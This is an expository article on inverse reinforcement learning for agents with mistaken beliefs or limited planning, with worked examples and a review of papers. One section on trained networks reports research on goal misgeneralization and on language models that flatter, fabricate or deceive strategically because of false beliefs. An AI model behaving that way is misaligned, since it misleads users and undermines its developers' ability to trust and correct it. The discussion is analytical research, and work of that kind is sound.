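# Inverse reinforcement learning for agents with mistaken beliefs or bounded planning

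## Goals, beliefs and planning as explanations of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify the reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Rawat and Rust (2026) mention a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can demonstrate such tasks far more easily than they can score them. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, which gives each state or action a number and formally represents the agent's goal.

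The observed agent may be a person, a simulated agent or a trained neural network. In every case, inferring its goals depends on an assumption about what it believes and how well it plans. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. The person probably wanted a drink and didn't know about the closure, but an analyst who assumes they knew has to find some other motive, such as a fondness for walking.

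### From reward to behaviour and back

Researchers usually set the problem up as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ (the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

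$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is what the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An optimal agent always takes the action with the highest $Q$.

The inverse problem starts from the other end. The analyst knows the states, the actions, the dynamics, the discount factor and the policy, and looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal. In machine learning the idea goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of solutions. When reward depends only on the state, the requirement comes down to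 an inequality for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the definition of $Q$:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The chosen action must lead to states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, passes this test because it gives every state the same value. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. To get around it, they use a heuristic that prefers, among the rewards that fit, one that distinguishes the observed policy as much as possible from other policies. Linear programming can find such a reward efficiently.

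Their method also makes the strong assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal. Suppose an agent goes to one café on nine days out of ten and to another on the tenth, with nothing else different between the days. Its behaviour can be strictly optimal only if it values both cafés exactly equally. To learn anything from such a record, the analyst has to allow that the agent sometimes chooses an option it values less.

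### The Boltzmann model

The standard way to allow for it is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly choices follow value. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it becomes optimal. Between two actions whose values differ by one unit, an agent with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with $\beta = 3$ takes it 95% of the time. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives the relation that makes the model so convenient for inference:

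$$\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\bigl[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\,\bigr]$$

The equation relates choice frequencies, on the left, to value differences, on the right. It is an observation model, which is the analyst's assumption about how reward, beliefs and planning produce behaviour.

The randomness in the formula doesn't have to represent error. In the economic version that Rawat and Rust derive, the agent always takes the best option, but part of its reward is invisible to the analyst and changes from one occasion to the next. For example, a friend might have been waiting at the other café on the tenth day. Machine-learning researchers reach the same formula by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications, including one in which the agent has to spend energy to find out which option is best.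 In problems with many steps, $Q$ in these derivations also includes the effect of randomness in the agent's later choices.

### The walk to the closed café

Now make the walk to the café a regular event. On nine mornings in ten the agent walks to a café that is closed, although an open one is near, and on the remaining morning it goes to the open one. Each walk is a single choice, so $Q$ is just the reward for ending up at one place or the other. An analyst who sets $\beta = 1$ and assumes that the agent's beliefs are true can read off the answer:

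$$Q(\text{closed}) - Q(\text{open}) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

On this analysis, the agent likes standing in front of a locked door 2.2 units better than drinking coffee.

Observing more mornings narrows down the size of the gap, given the model, but does not show whether the agent knew that the café was closed. As long as the proportion holds, the estimate stays at 2.2 and its standard error, roughly $3.3/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ mornings, shrinks from about 1 after ten mornings to about 0.1 after a thousand. Ten mornings favour a gap of 2.2 over no preference by about 40 to 1, and a hundred favour it by about $10^{16}$ to 1.

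Suppose instead that the agent is certain the closed café is open. It values coffee there at 4.2 units, coffee at the open café at 2 and a locked door at nothing. It will still walk to the closed café nine times in ten, because the difference in value is still 2.2. But that difference is now between two cups of coffee, so the prediction changes if the agent learns of the closure. The Boltzmann model then puts its chance of walking to the locked door the next morning at 12%, whereas an agent that really liked the locked door would keep going nine times in ten.

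Or perhaps the open café never crosses the agent's mind on most mornings. Say that it thinks of the open café with probability $c$, and otherwise goes to the usual place out of habit. When it does think of both, it follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, and $d$ is how much more it values the open café. It then ends up at the open café with probability

$$\frac{c}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

This comes to one in ten if $c = 1$ and $d = -2.2$ (the original analysis), if $c = 0.2$ and the agent is indifferent, or if $c$ is just over 0.1 and the agent strongly prefers the open café. Any $d$ from $-2.2$ upwards fits for some $c$. Here telling the agent about the closure might have little effect on its behaviour, since it wasn't comparing the options in the first place, whereas pointing across the street would have a large effect.

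Steinhardt and Evans point out that an analyst may also wrongly assume that an agent can take an action, and then conclude that the agent places a high value on not taking it. For example, the analyst might not know that the road to the open café is flooded. The order of the mornings can matter too. If all nine walks to the closed café came before the walk to the open one, the natural explanation is that the agent learned something. The formula above ignores order, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even the earlier methods that model human suboptimality assume the person's policy is fixed over time.

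### Random error and systematic bias

Random error here means error that is independent from one occasion to the next. The agent still chooses the better option more often in the long run, so an analyst with enough data can identify it. A systematic bias recurs in the same direction in the same circumstances, so more data doesn't average it out, and in a record of choices it looks just like a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

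The Boltzmann model can represent only the independent kind. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. B is the best route, and the analyst knows the commuter's reward function. For four days the commuter takes A. On the fifth day the Boltzmann model still predicts B with high confidence, because under that model past choices carry no information about the next one once the present state and the reward are known. In their alternative, the agent draws a whole policy, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, and then sticks to it. Under this model, four days of A make a fifth likely. It predicted the moves of real people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, far more accurately than the Boltzmann model did. In some environments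 the Boltzmann model did no better than a random baseline. But Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that the reward was known. An analyst who doesn't know it could explain the commuter's choices equally well by a liking for route A.

A better value of $\beta$ would not fix this for the café. The record determines only the product of $\beta$ and the value gap, so $\beta = 2$ gives a gap of 1.1 and $\beta = 0.5$ gives 4.4, and no positive $\beta$ puts the open café ahead. Tuning $\beta$ has some use when the data are more varied. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared three analysts of simulated people with common biases: one who left $\beta$ at 1, one who fitted it first, and one who had a perfect model of the bias. Fitting $\beta$ helped, but a tuned Boltzmann model could not always represent the biased behaviour accurately. Simulations in *Human irrationality*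 (2021) found that assuming Boltzmann noise for a short-sighted agent badly damages the inference.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an agent, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about finishing it, and puts it off until the last day. After six days, an analysis that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she then does the work, the estimate jumps back almost to where it began, and the analysis treats her whole history as the behaviour of a very noisy agent. When they added the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to the immediate present, the analysis never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

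### Reward, beliefs and planner

All of these cases become easier to describe if we split the agent into parts. One part is the reward function $R$. Another is what the agent believes, both about the current state of the world and about the dynamics; the dynamics it believes in, $\hat{P}$, are its internal dynamics, and they may differ from the real $P$. The remaining part is the planner, the procedure that turns reward and beliefs into a policy, errors included:

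$$\pi = \text{planner}(R, \text{beliefs})$$

In the café example, the analyst can explain the odd behaviour through $R$ (the agent likes going to locked doors), its beliefs (it thinks the café is open) or its planner (it considers only one café). The boundaries between these explanations are not perfectly sharp. An agent that has never heard of the open café, which is a gap in its beliefs, looks the same to an observer as one that knows of the café but fails to think of it, which is a fault in its planner.

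Researchers who build simulated agents have to decide explicitly whether to put each error in the planning algorithm or in its inputs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) starts from value iteration, a standard algorithm for computing an optimal policy. It changes the algorithm itself to produce short-sighted and time-inconsistent agents, but changes only the transition probabilities given to the algorithm to produce overconfident and underconfident ones.

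Evans and colleagues instead infer an agent's utility function, prior belief about the world, discount rate, noise level and type together. The type determines whether the agent discounts the future and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. Given a record of actions, Bayesian inference returns a probability for each combination. In one of their simulated episodes, the agent takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop in the area is closed. The agent may have gone the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop, its choices may be very noisy, or it may have set out for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The last explanation requires both a strong belief that the noodle shop is open and a high utility for noodles. If the agent doesn't believe that the shop is open, its route isn't evidence of whether it likes noodles.

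Analysts can't recover all the parts from behaviour alone, a result that Rawat and Rust trace back to the econometrics of the 1990s. They usually assume some of the parts and infer the rest. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, and infer only the reward. Analysts can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the reward is nearly certain, since the server wants to win the game. With the reward fixed, and with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the direction of the serves reveals how the players think their choices affect their chances.

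Accurate prediction does not show that a model has correctly separated a person's goals from their beliefs and planning. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. It could easily score higher than a model that has the right goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong.

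### Three fields with one problem

Researchers in economics, cognitive science and machine learning took up this problem for different reasons. The economic version is dynamic discrete choice. It grew out of Daniel McFadden's work on single choices in the 1970s, which John Rust extended in 1987 to choices with long-run consequences. Economists want to predict how people would behave under untried policies. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market whose builders estimated it under very high taxes on new cars, then used it to predict the effects of lower taxes.

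Cognitive scientists use a version of inverse reinforcement learning, called inverse planning, to study how people infer each other's mental states. The work of Evans and colleagues belongs partly to this line of research, because they showed people episodes from their simulations and asked for explanations. In the first experiment, 120 people who knew that the agent had accurate beliefs rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanations. When the agent might be ignorant, people offered a range of explanations, much like the model's. This is evidence that people allow for bias and false belief when they judge what others want. It doesn't show that their judgments are correct, because the agents were simulated and had no actual mental states to compare with the judgments.

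Machine-learning researchers mostly aim to train a system that does what the demonstrators wanted. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. They describe the economic and machine-learning research as independent in origin, though the two fields later arrived at much the same mathematics. "Independent" may be slightly too strong, because Russell's 1998 abstract already cites papers by the economists Rust and Thomas Sargent.

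### Why the split matters for trained networks

Most of these methods model people, but a trained neural network can go wrong in the same ways as the café-goer. It may have a goal that its developers didn't intend, lack a fact, or plan badly despite having the right goal and facts. The developers would change the training signal in the first case, supply information in the second, and give the network more practice or more time to compute in the third.

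Improving an agent's beliefs can do harm when the fault lies in its goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a policy that plans with a learned model of the dynamics and a learned model of reward. If the policy fails in new situations out of incompetence, a better dynamics model will probably help. If its reward model is systematically off, a better dynamics model can make matters worse, because the policy then pursues the wrong goal more competently. They call competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations goal misgeneralization. Their argument is conceptual and they report no experiment for it, but it follows directly from separating beliefs from goals, since better beliefs make a planner more effective at pursuing whatever its reward model favours.

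*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attributes bad behaviour to false beliefs. Its theoretical agent chooses among world models, none of which is quite true. The agent settles on the one that best fits the data its own actions produce, then acts optimally on that model. This can make bad behaviour self-confirming. A language model that can't tell approval from accuracy flatters its users, gets approval, and never sees the evidence that would correct it. Xu and colleagues conclude that flattery, fabrication and strategic deception are rational responses to false beliefs, and that developers should work on a system's beliefs as well as its rewards. They report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because their framework stipulates what the agent wants. A network that had come to want approval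 would flatter its users even if its beliefs were true.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the error in language models is systematic. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. If this holds more widely, an analyst who infers a network's goal from its every failure will often be interpreting random variation.

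Hägele and colleagues equate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But they measure bias against the correct answer, so false beliefs and faulty planning count towards it just as much as unintended goals. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times out of thirty is probably mistaken about chemistry rather than pursuing a wrong objective.

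## Agents with false beliefs about how the world works

Someone who walks to a closed café thinking it is open is wrong about the current state of the world. An agent can also be wrong about the dynamics, meaning what its actions lead to. For example, a driver may see a wet road and the bend ahead correctly but brake too late because they misjudge how far the car will slide.

To model an error about the state, the analyst gives the agent a belief $b(s)$, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. The agent can't see the state directly, so it acts on $b$. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

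$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

Here $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability of seeing $o$ in state $s'$. A decision problem of this form is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. To model an error about the dynamics, the analyst lets the agent see the state but plan with its internal dynamics $\hat{P}$ instead of the real $P$:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

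An agent can have false beliefs about both the state and the dynamics if it also uses $\hat{P}$ to update its belief about the state. Observation often corrects errors about the state, but errors about the dynamics affect every plan the agent makes until it notices that its predictions fail, which sometimes never happens. For example, an agent that overestimates the danger of a path will avoid it and so never discover the mistake, which makes the belief self-confirming in the way Xu and colleagues describe.

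### The icy path

Suppose an agent can walk home by a long safe path, worth 7, or a short icy path, worth $9 - px$, where $p$ is the chance of a fall and $x$ is the reward lost in a fall. The agent prefers the icy path when $px$ is below 2. If it believes $p = 0.05$ and takes the icy path, we can infer only that $x$ is below 40. But the real chance of a fall is 0.4, and an analyst who assumes the agent knows this will conclude that $x$ is below 5.

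If a fall reduces the agent's reward by 30, the agent believes the icy path is worth 7.5, but its true value is $-3$. The analyst concludes that the agent hardly minds falling. An assistant built on that conclusion would always send the agent over the ice.

Watching more walks doesn't separate the agent's belief from the cost. If the agent follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and takes the ice on 73% of evenings, the two paths must differ by one unit in its own estimate, so $px = 1$. A belief of 0.05 and a cost of 20 fit this as well as a belief of 0.4 and a cost of 2.5. The two cases lead to different behavior only when someone tells the agent the real odds. It will then take the ice about once in 400 evenings if the cost is 20, and still on 73% of evenings if the cost is 2.5.

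The same choice could also come from an error about the state. The agent may know that people fall on ice 40% of the time but think there is only a one in eight chance that the path has frozen, which again gives 0.05. This agent will turn back when it sees the ice, whereas one with false internal dynamics will walk on. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know what the agent saw and when.

### False beliefs about where things are

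Cognitive scientists have built models that use this kind of evidence. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) modelled how people jointly attribute beliefs and desires to an agent. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) also modelled what the agent perceives, and tested their model on short animations.

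In one animation, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though that truck never appears in the animation.

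The model reaches the same answer by running a planner backwards. Let $b_0$ be the student's belief before he looks, $o$ what he sees, $b_1$ his belief afterwards, $R$ the value of each truck to him, $s$ the real situation and $a$ his action. Then

$$\Pr(b_0, b_1, R, o, s \mid a) \;\propto\; \Pr(a \mid b_1, R)\,\Pr(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\,\Pr(o \mid s)\,\Pr(b_0, R, s)$$

From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, a model of what the student can see from where he stands, a model of how he revises his belief, and a Boltzmann model of how he acts on it. The full version repeats this for every step of the walk. Baker and colleagues also subtract a small constant from the student's reward for each step. Without this penalty, walking past the Korean truck would not reduce his reward, so it would reveal little about what he hoped to find.

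Here, as on the ice, a stronger belief can explain the same choice with a weaker preference. Suppose, to simplify, that checking the far spot takes 1 unit of effort whatever he finds. Checking is worthwhile if the probability he assigns to finding the Mexican truck, times how much he prefers Mexican to Korean, is more than 1. At a probability of 10% he must prefer it by more than 10 units, and at 50% by more than 2. Turning back separately shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese by more than the effort of walking back.

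Baker and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the agent always knows where the trucks are. Under that assumption, the student has no reason to make his detour, and his actions cannot reveal that he likes the Mexican truck, because it is not on campus. NoCost removes the penalty for walking. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and predicts people's ratings from the direction of movement, with 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. Baker and colleagues report that the full model matched people's ratings closely in both experiments, and that TrueBelief could not reproduce people's joint judgments.

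Like the judgments that Evans and colleagues collected, these ratings show how people infer what others think and want, but not whether they infer it correctly. The model also assumes that the student knows how walking works, that his tastes don't change on the way, that he revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule and that he notices everything in his line of sight. If he absent-mindedly walked past the Korean truck without noticing it, the model would wrongly infer that he was hoping to find a truck he liked better.

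### Estimating reward and dynamics together

If the agent may be wrong about the dynamics, the obvious approach is to treat its internal dynamics as one more unknown and fit them along with the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set the problem up this way. They look for three things: the reward $R$, the agent's internal dynamics $\hat{P}$ and the real dynamics $P$. The log-likelihood of a record of states and actions is, up to a constant,

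$$\sum_t \Bigl[\log \pi_{R,\hat{P}}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

where $\pi_{R,\hat{P}}$ is the Boltzmann policy of an agent that wants $R$ and believes $\hat{P}$. The agent's choices depend on what it wants and believes, while the outcomes of those choices depend only on the real world. Their algorithm computes the policy for the current guess, works out how the likelihood would change with each parameter, adjusts all of them a little and repeats.

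In the experiments, however, Herman and colleagues set $\hat{P}$ equal to $P$. Their simulated agent crosses a grid based on a satellite image, and it knows that its moves succeed 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Because its beliefs are true, its choices are also evidence about the terrain. If it keeps walking around a forest, that suggests the forest is hard to cross, even if the agent never enters it. The method uses this evidence, and it needed far fewer demonstrations than two rival methods to get good estimates. It also did better than they did when Herman and colleagues transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second map. Since the agent knew the real dynamics, these results provide no evidence that the method can find a false belief. Herman and colleagues leave the difference between $\hat{P}$ and $P$ for future work.

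There is a good reason to expect trouble once the two come apart. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that without further assumptions the reward and the internal dynamics can't be identified together. Take any agent with reward $R$, internal dynamics $\hat{P}$ and resulting values $V$, and pick any other dynamics $P'$. Now change the reward to

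$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \bigl[P'(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]\,V(s')$$

The new reward exactly cancels the effect of the new beliefs. Every action keeps its value, so the policy is the same.

Suppose the agent on the icy path believes that $p = 0.05$ and loses 20 by falling. It values the ice at $9 - 0.05 \times 20 = 8$. An analyst who assumes that the agent knows the true probability, 0.4, gets a value of only $9 - 0.4 \times 20 = 1$, but can make up the difference by adding a reward of 7 for walking on ice, without changing the penalty for falling. This works only if the reward can depend freely on both state and action, so general results on identifying beliefs have to restrict that freedom or use other evidence.

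### Reducing the unknowns to a few numbers

In neuroscience experiments, the analyst often designs the task, which makes it easier to justify restrictive assumptions about the animal. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes that the animal knows the structure of the task but may be wrong about some of its parameters, and that it acts nearly optimally given the values it believes. The analyst then has to infer only a short list of rates, costs and rewards.

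The test case is a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a colour on the box hints at whether there is any inside. The animal's reward is 1 for food and 0.2 for resting in the middle, minus 0.3 for pressing the button to open a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. In box 1, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes these numbers are 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving the colours aside, these mistakes make it too optimistic soon after it empties the box and too pessimistic later on. After five steps it puts the chance of new food at 55%, when it is really 50%, and in the long run it expects the box to be full 67% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

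The analyst sees the animal's actions and everything the animal sees, but not its beliefs. Wu and colleagues use their current guess at the parameters to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment. They then adjust the parameters to make its actions more likely given those beliefs, and repeat both steps.

From 5,000 time steps, Wu and colleagues recovered values close to the true ones, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. The remaining errors have opposite effects on behaviour. The fitted animal expects food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real one does, which should make it press the button more, but it also finds pressing more costly, which makes it press less. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. They also simulated the fitted animal and found that it behaved much like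 the original, but this is a weak check because errors that cancel out in behaviour would also produce a match.

A real animal's senses are noisy, so the analyst doesn't know exactly what it sensed. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extend the method to this case and to continuous movement. They first train a neural network that takes the parameters as an input and learns to act well under every setting of them. They then search for the setting that makes the observed actions most likely, averaging over what the animal might have sensed. They report that this recovers the true parameters of simulated agents in a firefly-catching task that neuroscientists also use with real animals.

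Both versions depend on the analyst specifying the right family of tasks. For example, an animal might superstitiously believe that food in one box makes food in the other more likely. Wu and colleagues point out that an analyst could add this belief to the model and test for it, but the analyst has to think of it first.

### Learning beliefs where the goal is known

Another option is to watch the agent do something whose reward is already known. On the icy path, suppose the agent sometimes carries a parcel, and the penalty for a fall is then known to be 10. If it takes the ice on 82% of those evenings, the gap in value is 1.5, so $2 - 10p = 1.5$ and $p = 0.05$. On ordinary walks, where $px = 1$, the penalty must therefore be 20.

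*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm. Each training task has its own known reward and action values, but all tasks share one $\hat{P}$. The algorithm looks for the $\hat{P}$ and action values that make the observed actions most likely under the Boltzmann model, and penalises action values that differ from those implied by the reward and $\hat{P}$. One task is usually too few, because if the agent only heads for one target, a $\hat{P}$ in which every action leads straight to that target can also explain its behaviour.

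They first tested the algorithm on simulated users. In a grid of 49 squares, they scrambled a user's controls, so the button the user thought meant "left" might mean "down". The algorithm learned the user's beliefs more accurately when it had data for more targets, and did worse when the scrambling varied from place to place. In a second test, the user steered a sliding object but believed it had no inertia, and so kept overshooting. The algorithm recovered this belief correctly.

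They then used the learned beliefs to infer an unknown reward in the grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user knows the real controls, failed, but it recovered accurate rewards when given the learned $\hat{P}$. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle also learn without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct dynamics too hard to find.

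Their study of real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. The algorithm inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it does. For each key press, the assistance computed where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it there.

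With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often ($F(1,11) = 109.58$ and $126.33$, both $p < 0.0001$). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and with "I landed between the flags" from 1.92 to 4.00. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players took 84 actions per minute, up from 18.

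Reddy and colleagues take this as support for the beliefs they inferred. It is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence about what the players believed, which nobody measured independently. A player who knew exactly how fast the craft falls but reacted too late would also seem to be playing a slower game and would also benefit from a slower craft, and the study had no condition that only slowed the game down. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too much work. The human study did not infer any unknown rewards, so the evidence that the method corrects a reward estimate comes only from the simulated grid.

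The method also works only if the agent's beliefs stay the same across tasks and over time. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the controls awkward, but not for a beginner who is learning. In the continuous tasks, $\hat{P}$ had only a handful of parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that more parameters would require a better way of ruling out implausible dynamics.

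### A prior on how accurate the agent is

Wei and colleagues rule out implausible dynamics with a prior. They choose $R$ and $\hat{P}$ to maximise the average, over the record, of

$$\log \pi_{R,\hat{P}}(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$$

The first term rewards explaining the agent's choices, and the second rewards internal dynamics that predict what happened next. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ according to how accurate they think the agent's beliefs are.

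They show the effect of $\lambda$ in a grid of 25 squares, where a simulated expert walks from one corner to the opposite one and all the reward is at the goal. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the reward estimate put only 21% of its weight on the goal square, against 43% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 41% with $\lambda = 10$. The dynamics estimated with $\lambda = 0.001$ also included many illegal diagonal moves towards the goal. When the prior only weakly ties the estimated dynamics to the real ones, the algorithm can explain an action either by a reward for where it leads or by the agent's mistaken belief that it leads somewhere better.

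Wei and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots, using ten expert demonstrations per robot and a setting that strongly favours accurate beliefs. Their algorithms had the best average score in six of nine comparisons and came very close in two more. "Robust" in the paper's title describes the learned policies. Where data are lacking, the method plans for the worst dynamics it can't rule out, so the policies are less likely to depend on an optimistic guess.

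None of this tests whether the method can recover a false belief, and a prior that favours accurate beliefs may hide one. Suppose the analyst has seen the agent fall on 40 of 100 icy walks. The agent's choices establish only that $px = 1$, so they fit equally well at any $p$, and the estimate depends on the prior alone. For any $\lambda$ above zero, that estimate is $p = 0.4$ with a cost of 2.5. This repeats the analyst's original mistake of assuming that the agent knew the odds. To avoid it, the analyst needs separate evidence about the belief, such as choices with known stakes, an answer to a direct question or, for a language model, a probe of its internal activations. Wei and colleagues leave the search for suitable priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

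## Agents that search only so far ahead

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still act badly because it can't work out everything that follows from them. A chess player knows the rules, and in principle the rules determine the best move, but in most positions nobody can look far enough ahead to find it. The Boltzmann model cannot represent this kind of failure because it makes a mistake less likely the more reward the agent would lose by it, however hard the mistake is to see.

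In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze that contains a blue star and an orange star. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. When the path to the orange star is harder to find but no longer than before, it goes to the blue one. A Boltzmann agent would choose between the stars in the same way in both mazes because the stars and the distances have not changed.

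### A reward beyond the search depth

An agent's search depth $d$ is how many steps ahead it looks before it falls back on a rough estimate of value. If $h(s)$ is that rough estimate, or heuristic, the agent values a state at

$$V_0(s) = h(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \max_a \Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{d-1}(s')\Bigr]$$

An agent with a large enough search depth $d$ plans optimally. But an agent that looks only one step ahead also acts optimally if its heuristic $h$ is exactly right. An analyst who wants to infer how far ahead an agent looks therefore has to assume something about its heuristic.

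Suppose an agent must choose between a path to a reward of 3, two steps away, and a path to a reward of 10, five steps away. There is no discounting, and the heuristic is zero everywhere. With a search depth of three, the agent estimates the first path at 3 and the second at 0. If it follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ on these estimates, it chooses the near reward 95% of the time. An analyst who assumes that the agent plans all the way to the end will conclude that it values the near reward 3 units more than the far one, when it actually values the near reward 7 units less.

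If the 10 is moved to within three steps, the agent sees both rewards and takes the 10 more than 99.9% of the time. An agent that really preferred the near reward by 3 units would take the near reward 95% of the time in this layout too. The analyst has to treat the two layouts separately to notice this difference. If the analyst pools the data, with half from each layout, the agent takes the near reward about 48% of the time and seems almost indifferent. Without discounting, both layouts offer the same values, so a Boltzmann model with full planning predicts the same choices in both for any $\beta$.

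An agent that discounts steeply would also pass up the reward of 10 when it is five steps away and take it when it is three steps away. At $\gamma = 0.6$, the near reward is worth 1.08 now, and the far one is worth 0.78 at five steps and 2.16 at three. To tell the two agents apart, the analyst can increase the far reward without moving it. The discounting agent will switch once the reward exceeds about 14, but the agent with a search depth of three will ignore it at any size. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, show formally that cutting off the sum of rewards after a fixed number of steps is not equivalent to any change in the discount factor.

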